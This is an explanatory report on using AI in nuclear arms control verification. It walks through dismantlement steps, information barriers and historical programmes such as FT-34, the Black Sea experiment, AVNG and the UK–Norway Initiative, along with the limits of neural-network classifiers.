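# Can AI Help Verify Arms Control and Warhead Dismantlement?

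## What has to be verified and why warheads are hard to inspect

Arms control verification means checking that a state keeps its promise to limit or destroy weapons. Nuclear arms agreements have mostly covered missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough for satellites to photograph. A warhead, the part that explodes, is much smaller. It has a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium surrounded by conventional explosive, is often no taller than a person, and can't be identified by sight once it is in a crate. The United States and Russia have never had a treaty under which inspectors confirmed that an object was a warhead and then followed it until workers took it apart.

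In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them on missiles or with bomber forces. Russia and the United States also each hold more than 1,000 retired warheads. They are dismantling these on their own and appear to dismantle fewer each year. The retired warheads would be the obvious place to start a verified programme. Researchers have proposed using AI for parts of such a programme, and which parts make sense depends on what the work involves.

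### The steps of a verified dismantlement

Suppose a state (the host) agrees to dismantle 100 warheads of one type, and another state or an international body (the inspector) checks that it does.

Verification begins with a declaration of how many warheads there are, their types, the buildings that hold them and their serial numbers. The declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives inspectors specific claims to test. Without it, outsiders have little to go on. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's military stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think it is probably closer to 4,400. The difference of about 200 warheads between these two well-informed estimates is twice the size of the whole programme in this example.

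Next the inspector has to confirm that the object in the first container is a warhead of the declared type. Weapons laboratories have worked on this step for decades, mostly by measuring radiation. *Warhead Confirmation & Radiation Measurements*, a reading list from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, has about fifty entries, the oldest from 1991.

A confirmed warhead may then wait a long time to be dismantled. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* reports that the United States took roughly 15 years to dismantle its 400 W84 warheads, an average of about 27 a year. If the plant opens a warhead years after an inspector confirmed it, the inspector needs evidence that it is the same object. Chain of custody provides this evidence through seals, tags, cameras and records that link the item checked earlier to the one being dismantled.

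During dismantlement, workers separate the explosive from the nuclear core, and the host country will not let foreign inspectors watch. The usual proposal is for inspectors to search the room beforehand, watch the doors, and check that one warhead goes in, that one container of plutonium and one of explosive come out, and that nothing is left behind. The United States assembles and disassembles all its warheads at one plant, Pantex in Texas, so the buildings inspectors would visit also serve the active arsenal.

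Plutonium from a dismantled warhead could still go into a new one, so the programme also has to cover disposal, through monitored storage, conversion into reactor fuel or burial in a form that is hard to reuse.

Inspectors also have to check for warheads that the host never declared. A host could honestly dismantle all 100 declared warheads and keep another 50 in a tunnel, and no measurement of the 100 would reveal the others. Inspectors would need short-notice visits to suspicious sites, old production records, satellite images and ordinary intelligence, and even then they could only make a hidden stock less likely.

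### Proof against secrecy

The inspector's interests and the host's conflict most directly over confirmation, because better evidence also reveals more about the weapon. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at energies particular to each isotope (each variant of the element), and plutonium also gives off a steady stream of neutrons. A good detector sorts the gamma rays by energy into a detailed spectrum, from which a specialist can recognise weapon material, work out its isotopic make-up and learn something about what surrounds it. With a neutron measurement as well, the specialist can estimate the mass. These details are design secrets. A rival could use them to look for weaknesses, and an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons could take home knowledge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help that country acquire.

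Researchers often propose two ways to inspect warheads without revealing secret information. An information barrier is equipment or software that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, usually pass or fail. A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces the inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both methods require the two sides to agree first on what counts as a pass.

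One option is an attribute check, which tests whether the item has agreed properties. The parties might agree that a warhead of this type contains more than two kilograms of plutonium with the isotopic mix typical of weapons. If they set the threshold well below the true mass, passing reveals very little about the warhead. But passing is also weak evidence that the item is a warhead, since a steel drum containing two and a half kilograms of the right plutonium would pass too.

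A template check instead compares the item with a reference item that both sides already accept as a genuine warhead. Nobody has to specify a mass or any other property, and the drum of plutonium fails because its radiation pattern differs. But the check is only reliable if the reference is genuine. If the host supplies a dummy as the reference, 99 more dummies will match it. A common remedy is to let the inspector choose the reference at random from missiles on duty, on the assumption that a state would not arm those missiles with dummies.

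The drum and the dummy are both hoaxes, meaning objects that a host falsely presents as genuine warheads. A check can reject a genuine warhead, which is a false alarm, or pass a fake one, which is a missed hoax. Reducing one error can increase the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose a genuine warhead produces 10,000 neutron counts in a minute and a hoax with slightly less plutonium produces 9,500, and both figures vary at random by about 100. With a cut-off at 9,750, the check rejects about 6 genuine warheads in 1,000 and passes about 5 hoaxes in 1,000. If the parties lower the cut-off to 9,650 because the host complains about false alarms, those fall to about 2 in 10,000, but about 6 hoaxes in 100 now pass. Counting for four minutes instead of one, with the cut-off halfway between the two expected counts, brings both error rates below one in a million. But the longer count also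 measures the host's plutonium more precisely, and the host wants to keep that amount secret.

Random measurement error is easier to handle because repeating the measurement reduces it. A fake warhead that exploits a property the inspection does not measure will pass every time, as will any copies of it.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. Authentication is the inspector's assurance that the equipment measures accurately and that nobody has rigged it to pass fakes. A detector built by the host might contain a hidden switch that lets an operator trigger a passing result. Certification is the host's assurance that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets. A detector built by the inspector might store the full spectrum on a concealed chip, or produce a spark next to high explosive. Each side wants to be the last to handle the device before the measurement, and the host will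 not let the inspector take it away afterwards.

### Why New START avoided the problem

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. A launcher is a missile silo, a mobile missile vehicle, a submarine's missile tube or a bomber. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* applies these rules to the American submarine fleet. Fourteen submarines with 20 missiles each count as 280 launchers. With two submarines in overhaul, at most 240 launchers count as deployed, carrying around 1,000 warheads.

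The host declared how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors then arrived at short notice, picked a missile and counted the covered re-entry vehicles at its front end. Re-entry vehicles are the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads on the way down. The rule for bombers was cruder. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Warheads in storage did not count.

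So inspectors counted cones without establishing that any of them contained a warhead. Under a cap they hardly needed to, because a dummy on a missile uses up part of the host's own allowance, and the cheating to worry about is a missile with more warheads than the host declared. If an object looked like an extra warhead and the host said it was harmless, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, since showing that an object is not nuclear reveals no secrets. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a proposal for monitoring by satellite, relies on the same logic. It suggests that hosts display their re-entry vehicles to passing satellites, which could not distinguish warheads from decoys but would still set an upper limit on the number of warheads. In dismantlement, by contrast, the host gains by passing off a dummy as a warhead and keeping the real one, so counting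 cones verifies very little.

The treaty also stopped counting a warhead once crews took it off a missile and stored it in a bunker. Its rules covered how to eliminate silos and bombers, but not how to destroy warheads. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) says such agreements assume that weapons are visible and tied to physical infrastructure. That assumption suits silos and submarines but is poorly suited to a crate in a bunker. As a result, both countries kept large reserves. Morić and Korda warn that each could load hundreds of stored warheads back onto existing missiles, possibly doubling the number deployed within a few years.

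Even the counting stopped before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped when the pandemic began in March 2020 and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the next month Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. But Morić and Korda note that the two countries were still exchanging launch notices in late 2025 under a separate 1988 agreement.

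### What has limited the arsenals since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit has replaced it. Gebara (2026) told a US House committee that April that the United States and Russia had no formal constraint between them. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. Washington never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed this, but American officials did not.

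On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov made a one-sided promise to the Russian parliament that Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). It looks uncertain whether the United States will keep observing them. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Congress has paid for reopening missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on the Minuteman III, the country's land-based long-range missile. That August, officials previewing a review of nuclear forces did not say whether the deployed force would grow.

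Diplomacy since then has produced one declaration, which the presidents of the United States, China and Russia released when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and did not mention arms reduction talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A day later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for expecting a formal dialogue, either with Washington alone or with both Washington and Beijing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). In December, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

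Industrial delays also limit how fast countries can expand their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule and America's Sentinel at least four. But these delays do not stop either country from putting more warheads on its existing missiles, which is the change satellites are least able to detect.

### Three jobs for AI

Proposals to use AI in verification cover very different tasks. The most ambitious is using software to determine from radiation measurements whether a sealed container holds a warhead. The software works at the confirmation step and processes the host's most closely held secrets. Both sides have to trust it because the inspector sees only the result, not the data.

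Reading images and sensor records is more familiar work, such as counting bombers in satellite pictures or searching months of footage of a storage door to find when somebody opened it. Morić and Korda propose using AI to detect, classify and count bombers in optical and radar images, and illustrate this with aircraft and helicopters that software picked out at Dyagilevo air base in Russia. Errors here are much easier to catch because a person can check the picture.

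AI might also help analysts weigh evidence. Software could compare declarations with production records, trade data and past inspection reports, and flag discrepancies, such as a reactor whose stated plutonium output does not fit its operating history. This is mainly relevant to the search for undeclared warheads. Inspectors can run the software in their own country without the host's permission, but an analyst still has to decide whether a discrepancy means cheating or bad bookkeeping.

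For the radiation task, researchers usually propose a neural network classifier, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The input might be a spectrum, written as 1,000 counts, one for each energy band. The formula multiplies the counts by weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this over several layers until it produces one score between 0 and 1. Scores above a cut-off mean "warhead". The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. To train the network, its developers run thousands of spectra through it, each labelled as genuine or hoax. After each batch, an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. The developers then test the network on labelled spectra they kept out of training, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.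 If the test set holds 2,000 genuine items and 2,000 hoaxes, and the network rejects 20 of the genuine items and passes 40 of the hoaxes, its false alarm rate is 1% and its missed hoax rate is 2%. Those rates apply to items like the ones in the test set. The test gives no error rate for a kind of hoax that nobody thought to include, and the host has a strong incentive to look for one.

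## Past dismantlement programmes and what outsiders could check

In 1967 the United States tested human inspectors on real nuclear weapons and deliberate fakes, measuring how often they raised false alarms and how often they missed fakes. Most later programmes allowed less access to weapons, or none.

### The 1967 field test

The FT-34 test grew out of a diplomatic offer. The United States proposed to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Soviet negotiators objected that this was not disarmament, so in 1965 the United States offered to obtain the material by destroying weapons under inspection. Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had run since 1963, then tested this approach at four American weapons plants. The agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969),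 now partly declassified, reports the results.

Workers took apart 40 weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, in batches of ten real weapons and eight fakes. The 26 inspectors in the main test, nearly all serving military officers, had ten days of training. They toured the buildings before and after each batch, examined the weapons, watched the explosive burn and followed the analysis of the recovered plutonium and uranium, but they did not see the disassembly itself. They had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it.

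The organisers designed three of the four kinds of fake to each fail at a particular level of access. A practice bomb with a ball of plutonium hung in foam would look wrong through an open access door. An imitation artillery shell contained a kilogram each of uranium-235 and uranium-238, a combination that a gamma spectrometer should have exposed. An altered training bomb should have failed only under X-ray. The organisers expected the fourth kind, made from a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass every check.

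| What inspectors could use | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales and rulers, outside only | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also cameras, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

At the lowest level of access, 49% of the inspectors' judgements were correct. Calling every object real would have scored 56%. With X-rays, the score rose to 81%, but the teams still accepted 38% of the fakes as real. In a separate paper exercise, staff from the weapons laboratories got everything right only when they had complete information about the parts inside. Even then, some were only 99% sure that the weapons would explode with full force.

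The 38% figure depends heavily on which fakes the organisers chose. A quarter of the fakes were Hawks, which nobody expected the inspectors to catch, so the teams did fairly well against the rest. If more of the fakes had been Hawks, the rate would have been worse. A neural network's score on a test set likewise depends on which examples the set contains.

The last column of the table counts some secrets more than once, because inspectors could learn them at several plants. Without the repeats, the lowest level of access exposed 33 secrets and the highest 60, so greater access exposed fewer additional secrets than the table suggests. Even limited access revealed a surprising amount. Inspectors worked out the size of plutonium cores from empty shipping containers. The length of an antenna on the outside of one weapon revealed the frequency of its radar fuze. One team collected a speck of material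 from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and its analysis revealed classified information.

The agency estimated that a purpose-built plant could cut the number of items exposed at the lowest level from 34 to one, but inspectors there would still mostly be guessing. With X-rays, 59 items would remain exposed even in the new plant.

Inspectors did worse in the laboratory. To test whether a host could misstate how much weapons material it was giving up, plant staff secretly interfered with 187 of 504 steps in the analysis. For example, they heated a hidden filament by remote control so that a mass spectrometer measured their sample instead of the inspectors'. Inspectors caught seven of the 187, mostly because equipment failed or someone made a mistake. One technician mentioned in front of them that a part of the spectrometer had been changed the night before. Three professional scientists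 then faced 12 of these tricks and caught none.

AI would not have helped much here, because the spectrometer gave an accurate reading of the wrong sample. Better analysis of that reading would have produced the same wrong answer. The agency's remedy was to increase inspectors' access by giving them complete control of the laboratory.

The inspectors' own limits caused other failures. Some could not interpret unusual gamma spectra, and on average they recorded only 56% of the classified information in front of them. They also copied figures wrongly and made mistakes converting kilograms to pounds. In the worst case, the weight of the parts coming out differed from the weight of the weapons going in by 800 pounds, which was about 3% of the batch's weight but about 93% of the weight of its fissile material. Software could help with the spectra and the arithmetic, but not with the plants' unreliable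 scales.

### A Soviet warhead in the Black Sea

The inspectors in FT-34 were Americans examining American weapons, but on 5 July 1989 American scientists measured a Soviet warhead. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) describes this as the first time either government had knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma detector close to one of its warheads.

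The experiment arose from a dispute over cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet Union wanted to limit them, and the United States replied that nobody could verify a limit. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged a test aboard the cruiser *Slava*, which carried one nuclear-armed missile for the occasion. Soviet weapons laboratories disapproved, but Mikhail Gorbachev overrode them, according to *Steve Fetter Oral History*, a 2026 interview with one of the American physicists.

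The Americans put a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Their hosts allowed ten minutes. The organiser of the American team, Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, a later account under the same title, says that they stretched this to about 24 by running set-up and calibration periods first, while a KGB officer stood over them. (Fetter remembers the limit as five minutes.)

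*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 counts per second above the warhead, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck. Peaks in the spectrum identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Another peak pointed to uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the visitors could also infer that the Soviet Union had made weapons uranium from used reactor fuel.

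But the detector had to be very close. The team calculated that it could probably have identified the materials from about four metres. Counting all gamma rays together would have worked only at two to five metres, because the natural background varied by about a factor of two across the ship and a cautious inspector would have to set the alarm threshold well above it. A bigger detector would not have solved that problem. Neutrons travelled further, and a Soviet helicopter with a large neutron detector picked up the warhead from as far as 76 metres, though two other Soviet instruments missed it.

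Everyone knew in advance which tube held the warhead. The experiment showed that scientists could detect an unshielded warhead at close range, but it did not test whether they could find a hidden one or reject a fake, because nobody searched the ship for other warheads and no fakes were used. Both teams agreed afterwards that a shielded warhead would be extremely hard to detect.

Fetter and his colleagues fitted simple models of a warhead to the measured spectrum and concluded that it did not reveal detailed design information, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Cochran reports that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, started from a library of US warhead designs and looked for parameters that best fitted the Soviet spectrum. They reportedly concluded that the warhead was a two-stage weapon fuelled by highly enriched uranium. So people who already knew how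 warheads work could learn more from the same 24 minutes of data. Software trained on secret designs could presumably do this matching faster, which gives a host another reason to keep its spectra from a rival.

Public data for training a neural network on real warheads is also scarce. In 2011 Cochran described the *Slava* measurement as the only unclassified gamma-ray spectrum of a nuclear warhead.

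### Missiles at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under it, American inspectors were already living beside a Soviet missile factory by the time of the Black Sea experiment. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, and inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow them up. But the treaty let the owner remove the nuclear device and guidance system from each missile first, so inspectors could confirm that the missiles were gone, but the owner kept the warheads.

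New production was harder to police. The plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, and it went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with one. The two had similar first stages, and an SS-25 canister was large enough to hide an SS-20. So the treaty provided for up to 30 Americans to monitor the plant's exits, which they did from 1988 to 2001, while inspectors from Moscow did the same at a plant in Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans measured vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, X-rayed part of the canisters, and could have up to eight canisters opened each year.

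Thirty people at one factory for 13 years comes to 390 person-years, much of it spent confirming that traffic was routine. Image recognition might have saved a good part of that labour by checking features such as the length of a lorry, which is not secret.

At missile bases, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the three-warhead SS-20 from the single-warhead missile. They measured neutrons outside a closed canister and compared the readings with those from a known missile. Three warheads give a different pattern from one, and the detector was too crude to reveal much about their design. The test could establish that a missile was not an SS-20, but not whether its single warhead was genuine, which the treaty did not require anyone to show.

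Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the INF Treaty's verification or in that of the two START treaties, and says that these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned missile. This is presumably the cruise missile that the United States accused Russia of testing in 2014. If so, much of the credit belongs to American intelligence, since the treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001. (American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009, but under START I, which covered long-range missiles.)

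### South Africa's bombs, after the fact

South Africa built six simple uranium bombs and part of a seventh, then took them apart with no foreign inspectors present. F. W. de Klerk's government ordered the dismantlement in 1990. Workers melted down the uranium, and officials had the design documents destroyed. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal the weapons programme until March 1993.

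The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, then had to reconstruct what had happened. Its inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared this with the amount in storage. Surviving records of the dismantlement helped them trace the uranium removed from the weapons. They also interviewed former staff, visited the buildings where the work was done, and watched workers make two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. They found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

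This was still weaker evidence than watching a sealed bomb go into a room and its uranium come out. Some uranium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, so an enrichment plant's records never balance exactly, and a small missing amount could be an ordinary loss or a hidden stock. The records also came from South Africa itself. The IAEA was fortunate that the new policy gave South Africa good reason to cooperate, and the country even let inspectors visit sites it had never declared.

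A language model could have helped these inspectors by reading years of plant logs, matching them against deliveries and flagging days when the figures looked odd or invented. But it couldn't have recovered the contents of documents that officials had destroyed, and someone would still have had to inspect the uranium in person.

### Buying the uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian weapons. Over 20 years, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each, into low-enriched fuel for American power stations. The congressional auditor, GAO (1999), reported that the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 came from 51 tonnes of the weapons uranium. At that pace, diluting all 500 tonnes would have taken more than 30 years, but Russia sped up and finished on schedule in 2013. At one point the fuel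 generated nearly 10% of American electricity.

*HEU Transparency Program*, a paper on the permanent US monitoring office in Russia, says that the agreement was meant to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties. Monitors could still visit each of four Russian plants up to six times a year, according to Sandia National Laboratories, which supplied some of the monitors. The United States also installed equipment at the three blending plants to measure the enrichment and flow of the uranium in the pipes.

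These measurements gave good evidence that Russia was diluting highly enriched uranium. The buyer could also weigh and analyse the product when it arrived. Russia had a strong commercial interest in delivering, with about $12 billion at stake.

The evidence that the uranium came from warheads was much weaker. Monitors did not watch Russian workers take warheads apart. They saw the uranium only after it had lost its weapon shape, when it would look much the same as uranium from a warehouse. Russia could in principle have met part of its quota from old stocks and kept the matching warheads. Even so, the programme turned 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel, which is a considerable achievement even if some of it did not come from warheads.

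An algorithm could look for odd readings in the pipe data, such as a flow that stops when the enrichment suggests it should continue. It could not show where the metal had been before it reached the monitors. To trace that, the United States would have needed access to the dismantlement plants, or a seal on each warhead that inspectors could follow to the blending plant.

### Withdrawals without inspectors

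After the Black Sea experiment, Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies move the tactical nuclear weapons on their surface ships to storage on land. Powell turned him down in December 1989. One of his reasons was that nobody had found an effective way to verify such a move.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that American surface ships would give up their tactical nuclear weapons as part of wider cuts. Gorbachev made a similar pledge on 5 October and said that some of the Soviet weapons would be destroyed. Cochran writes that the two sides carried out the pledges over the next two years or so, without a formal treaty or joint verification.

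This is probably the best historical argument against insisting on verification first. Neither government had to negotiate inspections of its ships, and either could have reversed course if the other cheated. But no inspector counted the warheads as they left service or followed them to a dismantlement plant, so outsiders now cannot say with confidence how many were destroyed and how many went into storage. Cochran argues that early verification would have made each side's later declarations more believable. An AI model can draw inferences from the scattered evidence that survives, but it can't replace the missing count.

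### Laboratory trials and the NuDiVe exercises

In 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki that the next arms treaty should cover the destruction of warheads. Three American weapons laboratories then released an *Interim Technical Report on Radiation Signatures for Monitoring Nuclear-Warhead Dismantlement*. They proposed measuring a warhead on its way into the dismantlement area, measuring the parts on their way out, and checking that the parts came from that warhead, so that nobody would have to watch the dismantlement itself.

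In one trial, staff at Pantex moved weapons and parts past a detector in a hallway at about four miles an hour. With a few seconds of data, objects of the same type matched closely and objects of different types matched poorly. This looks like a promising task for machine learning, but the method had limits that a better algorithm would not remove. It could not distinguish two warheads of the same design. The radiation also changes as plutonium ages, so reference measurements go out of date unless corrected. Finally, the report assumed that each object going in was a real weapon, while acknowledging that this was still difficult to prove.

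The treaty never materialised, but weapons laboratories went on to study ways of hiding such measurements from inspectors, in the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway Initiative, and a wider group of countries began to rehearse the surrounding procedures. France and Germany ran two NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) exercises at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022. The exercises were part of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, whose members include states with and without nuclear weapons.

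One team played the host and another played the inspectors in a simulated dismantlement of a stand-in warhead. The inspectors practised searching rooms, controlling doors, sealing containers and keeping track of the material. With no weapon present, the exercises could show whether the steps worked together and whether an international team could carry them out. They gave little evidence about how the team would do against a government determined to cheat.

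Exercises without a real weapon are also convenient for people building AI tools, because recordings of people opening doors and sealing containers in a mock facility need not contain warhead secrets. A host and an inspector could share the recordings, stage a few violations, and see which ones the software missed. This would be harder with measurements of real warheads, because the host would have to release the spectra first.

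## Information barriers: the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway Initiative

Government scientists have built several information barriers, and they mostly worked on the test objects their builders chose. It has been much harder to persuade the other side that the same device would give a true result on a real warhead.

### From detector to light

*The Attribute Measurement Technique*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the usual layout for an attribute check. Gamma and neutron detectors send signals to computers that calculate quantities such as the mass of plutonium. A comparator checks each quantity against the agreed threshold and produces a yes or a no. A data barrier then passes only those answers to a panel of red and green lights. Everything except the panel, the controls and the power supply is inside an enclosure.

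Each part could betray either side:

| Component | What would leak the host's secrets | What would let a fake pass |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Sending raw signals down a cable that leaves the enclosure | Adding counts that did not come from the item |
| Analysis computers | Keeping a spectrum after the power goes off | Working honestly on test sources only |
| Comparator | Reporting how far a value is from the threshold | Using a threshold other than the agreed one |
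| Data barrier | Passing anything beyond yes or no, for example in the timing of the answer | Turning a no into a yes |
| Lights, controls and power supply | Carrying a hidden signal out of the enclosure | Accepting a secret command from an operator |

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, list design rules that address most of these risks. The system should store no secrets when it is off, reveal nothing when it fails, and give off no stray radio, infrared or sound signals. It should do as little as possible beyond its task, and its documentation should be complete enough for a stranger to build a copy. Neither side may install a "black box", meaning any part the other side does not fully understand. A neural network fits badly with this last rule, because both sides could read every weight and still not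 know which objects it would pass.

### The Trilateral Initiative and AVNG

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer wanted for weapons. Some of it was still in the form of weapon parts, whose shape is secret. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) explains that the two countries could not normally have withdrawn the material once they had submitted it. To keep the raw data from inspectors, the experts settled on three yes-or-no questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold agreed for that site.

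Other American projects checked longer lists of attributes. A table in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) includes the plutonium's age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide, and, for a later system, the mass of high explosive. Any suitable lump of plutonium would pass the Trilateral Initiative's three checks, but this mattered less than it would in dismantlement, because the initiative aimed to lock up plutonium, whatever its shape.

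The answer to the second question depends on the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons-grade material. Both isotopes emit gamma rays with energies of around 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Because these energies are so close, a container wall weakens both signals by almost the same proportion and barely changes their ratio. Gamma rays of about this energy also penetrate fairly well. Göttsche and Kirchner calculate that 5.2 millimetres of lead stops half of them at 600 keV, compared with 0.3 millimetres at 150 keV.

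But 2.4 millimetres of plutonium also stops half of these gamma rays, so most of those that get out come from near the surface and are of little use for estimating the total mass. Neutrons escape from the whole object. When a plutonium-240 nucleus splits by itself, it usually releases several neutrons at once, and a neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive together. Software uses these counts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, then calculates the mass of plutonium-239 from the ratio of the two isotopes. If the counter finds 140 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.07, the item contains 2,000 grams of plutonium-239.

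The prototype, AVNG, combined a neutron multiplicity counter with a germanium gamma detector. Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in *AVNG* that all three parties helped with the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built it. AVNG relied more on software to protect secrets than earlier American systems did. Green lights indicated that plutonium was present, that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and that its mass was above two kilograms.

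The laboratory demonstrated AVNG to American visitors in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how the visitors sat in a conference room outside the secure area. Russian staff ran and filmed the tests in the mornings, and the Americans watched the video in the afternoons. To check that the video was not an old recording, the Americans handed over something unpredictable each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on screen. They also telephoned the staff and asked them to smile and wave at the camera.

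The staff measured two weapons-grade plutonium sources, of 3.5 kilograms and 1 kilogram, and another 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25. Only the 3.5-kilogram source met all three conditions. They also measured an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time. When staff opened a door, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power, the system shut down as designed.

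These were easy tests. A fourth source had a mass of two kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, which put it on both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it for the three days. The demonstration therefore did not show how often AVNG would make mistakes on borderline items.

AVNG had an open mode, which displayed the full data for unclassified items, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. If someone had rigged it to give false results only in secure mode, tests in open mode would have found nothing. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe the designers' solution in *AVNG Authentication Features*. One computer controlled the mode and another took the measurements. Data could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer received no signal indicating which mode was in use. A rigged measuring computer might still have distinguished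 a test source from a warhead by the radiation itself.

No one ever used AVNG to verify an agreement. The United States and Russia had declared the initiative complete in 2002, seven years before the demonstration. Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for it, recalled that new administrations in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Mayhew also says the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, how to pay for the programme or how to decide when plutonium was irreversibly out of weapons use. Cost was probably the least of these problems, since one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have resolved all three with more time, and blames the failure mainly on fading political will.

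### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the British could not share anything about warhead design. Each country built a prototype from the same design, using a germanium detector, ordinary commercial electronics and a light to show the result. The device deleted its data as soon as it showed the result. The first version was built to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium.

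Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe an exercise in June 2009 in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and British inspectors represented "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the supposed plutonium moved from container to container, and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that they had followed the declared object from start to finish.

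Other parts of the exercise went less well. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal properly. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, which gave them a chance to take measurements unsupervised. The host supplied the equipment, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. Most seriously, although four green lights helped to show that the inspectors were following the same object throughout, nothing proved that it was an Odin bomb to begin with. The two governments call this the initialisation problem.

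AI could play a modest role in checking the seals. Inspectors set glitter in adhesive on each seal, photographed the random pattern, and later flicked between old and new photographs to look for changes. This worked well, but opinions differed on relying on human judgement, and the two governments suggested automating the comparison. Inspectors could use their own software and computers for this, because photographs of glitter contain no weapon secrets.

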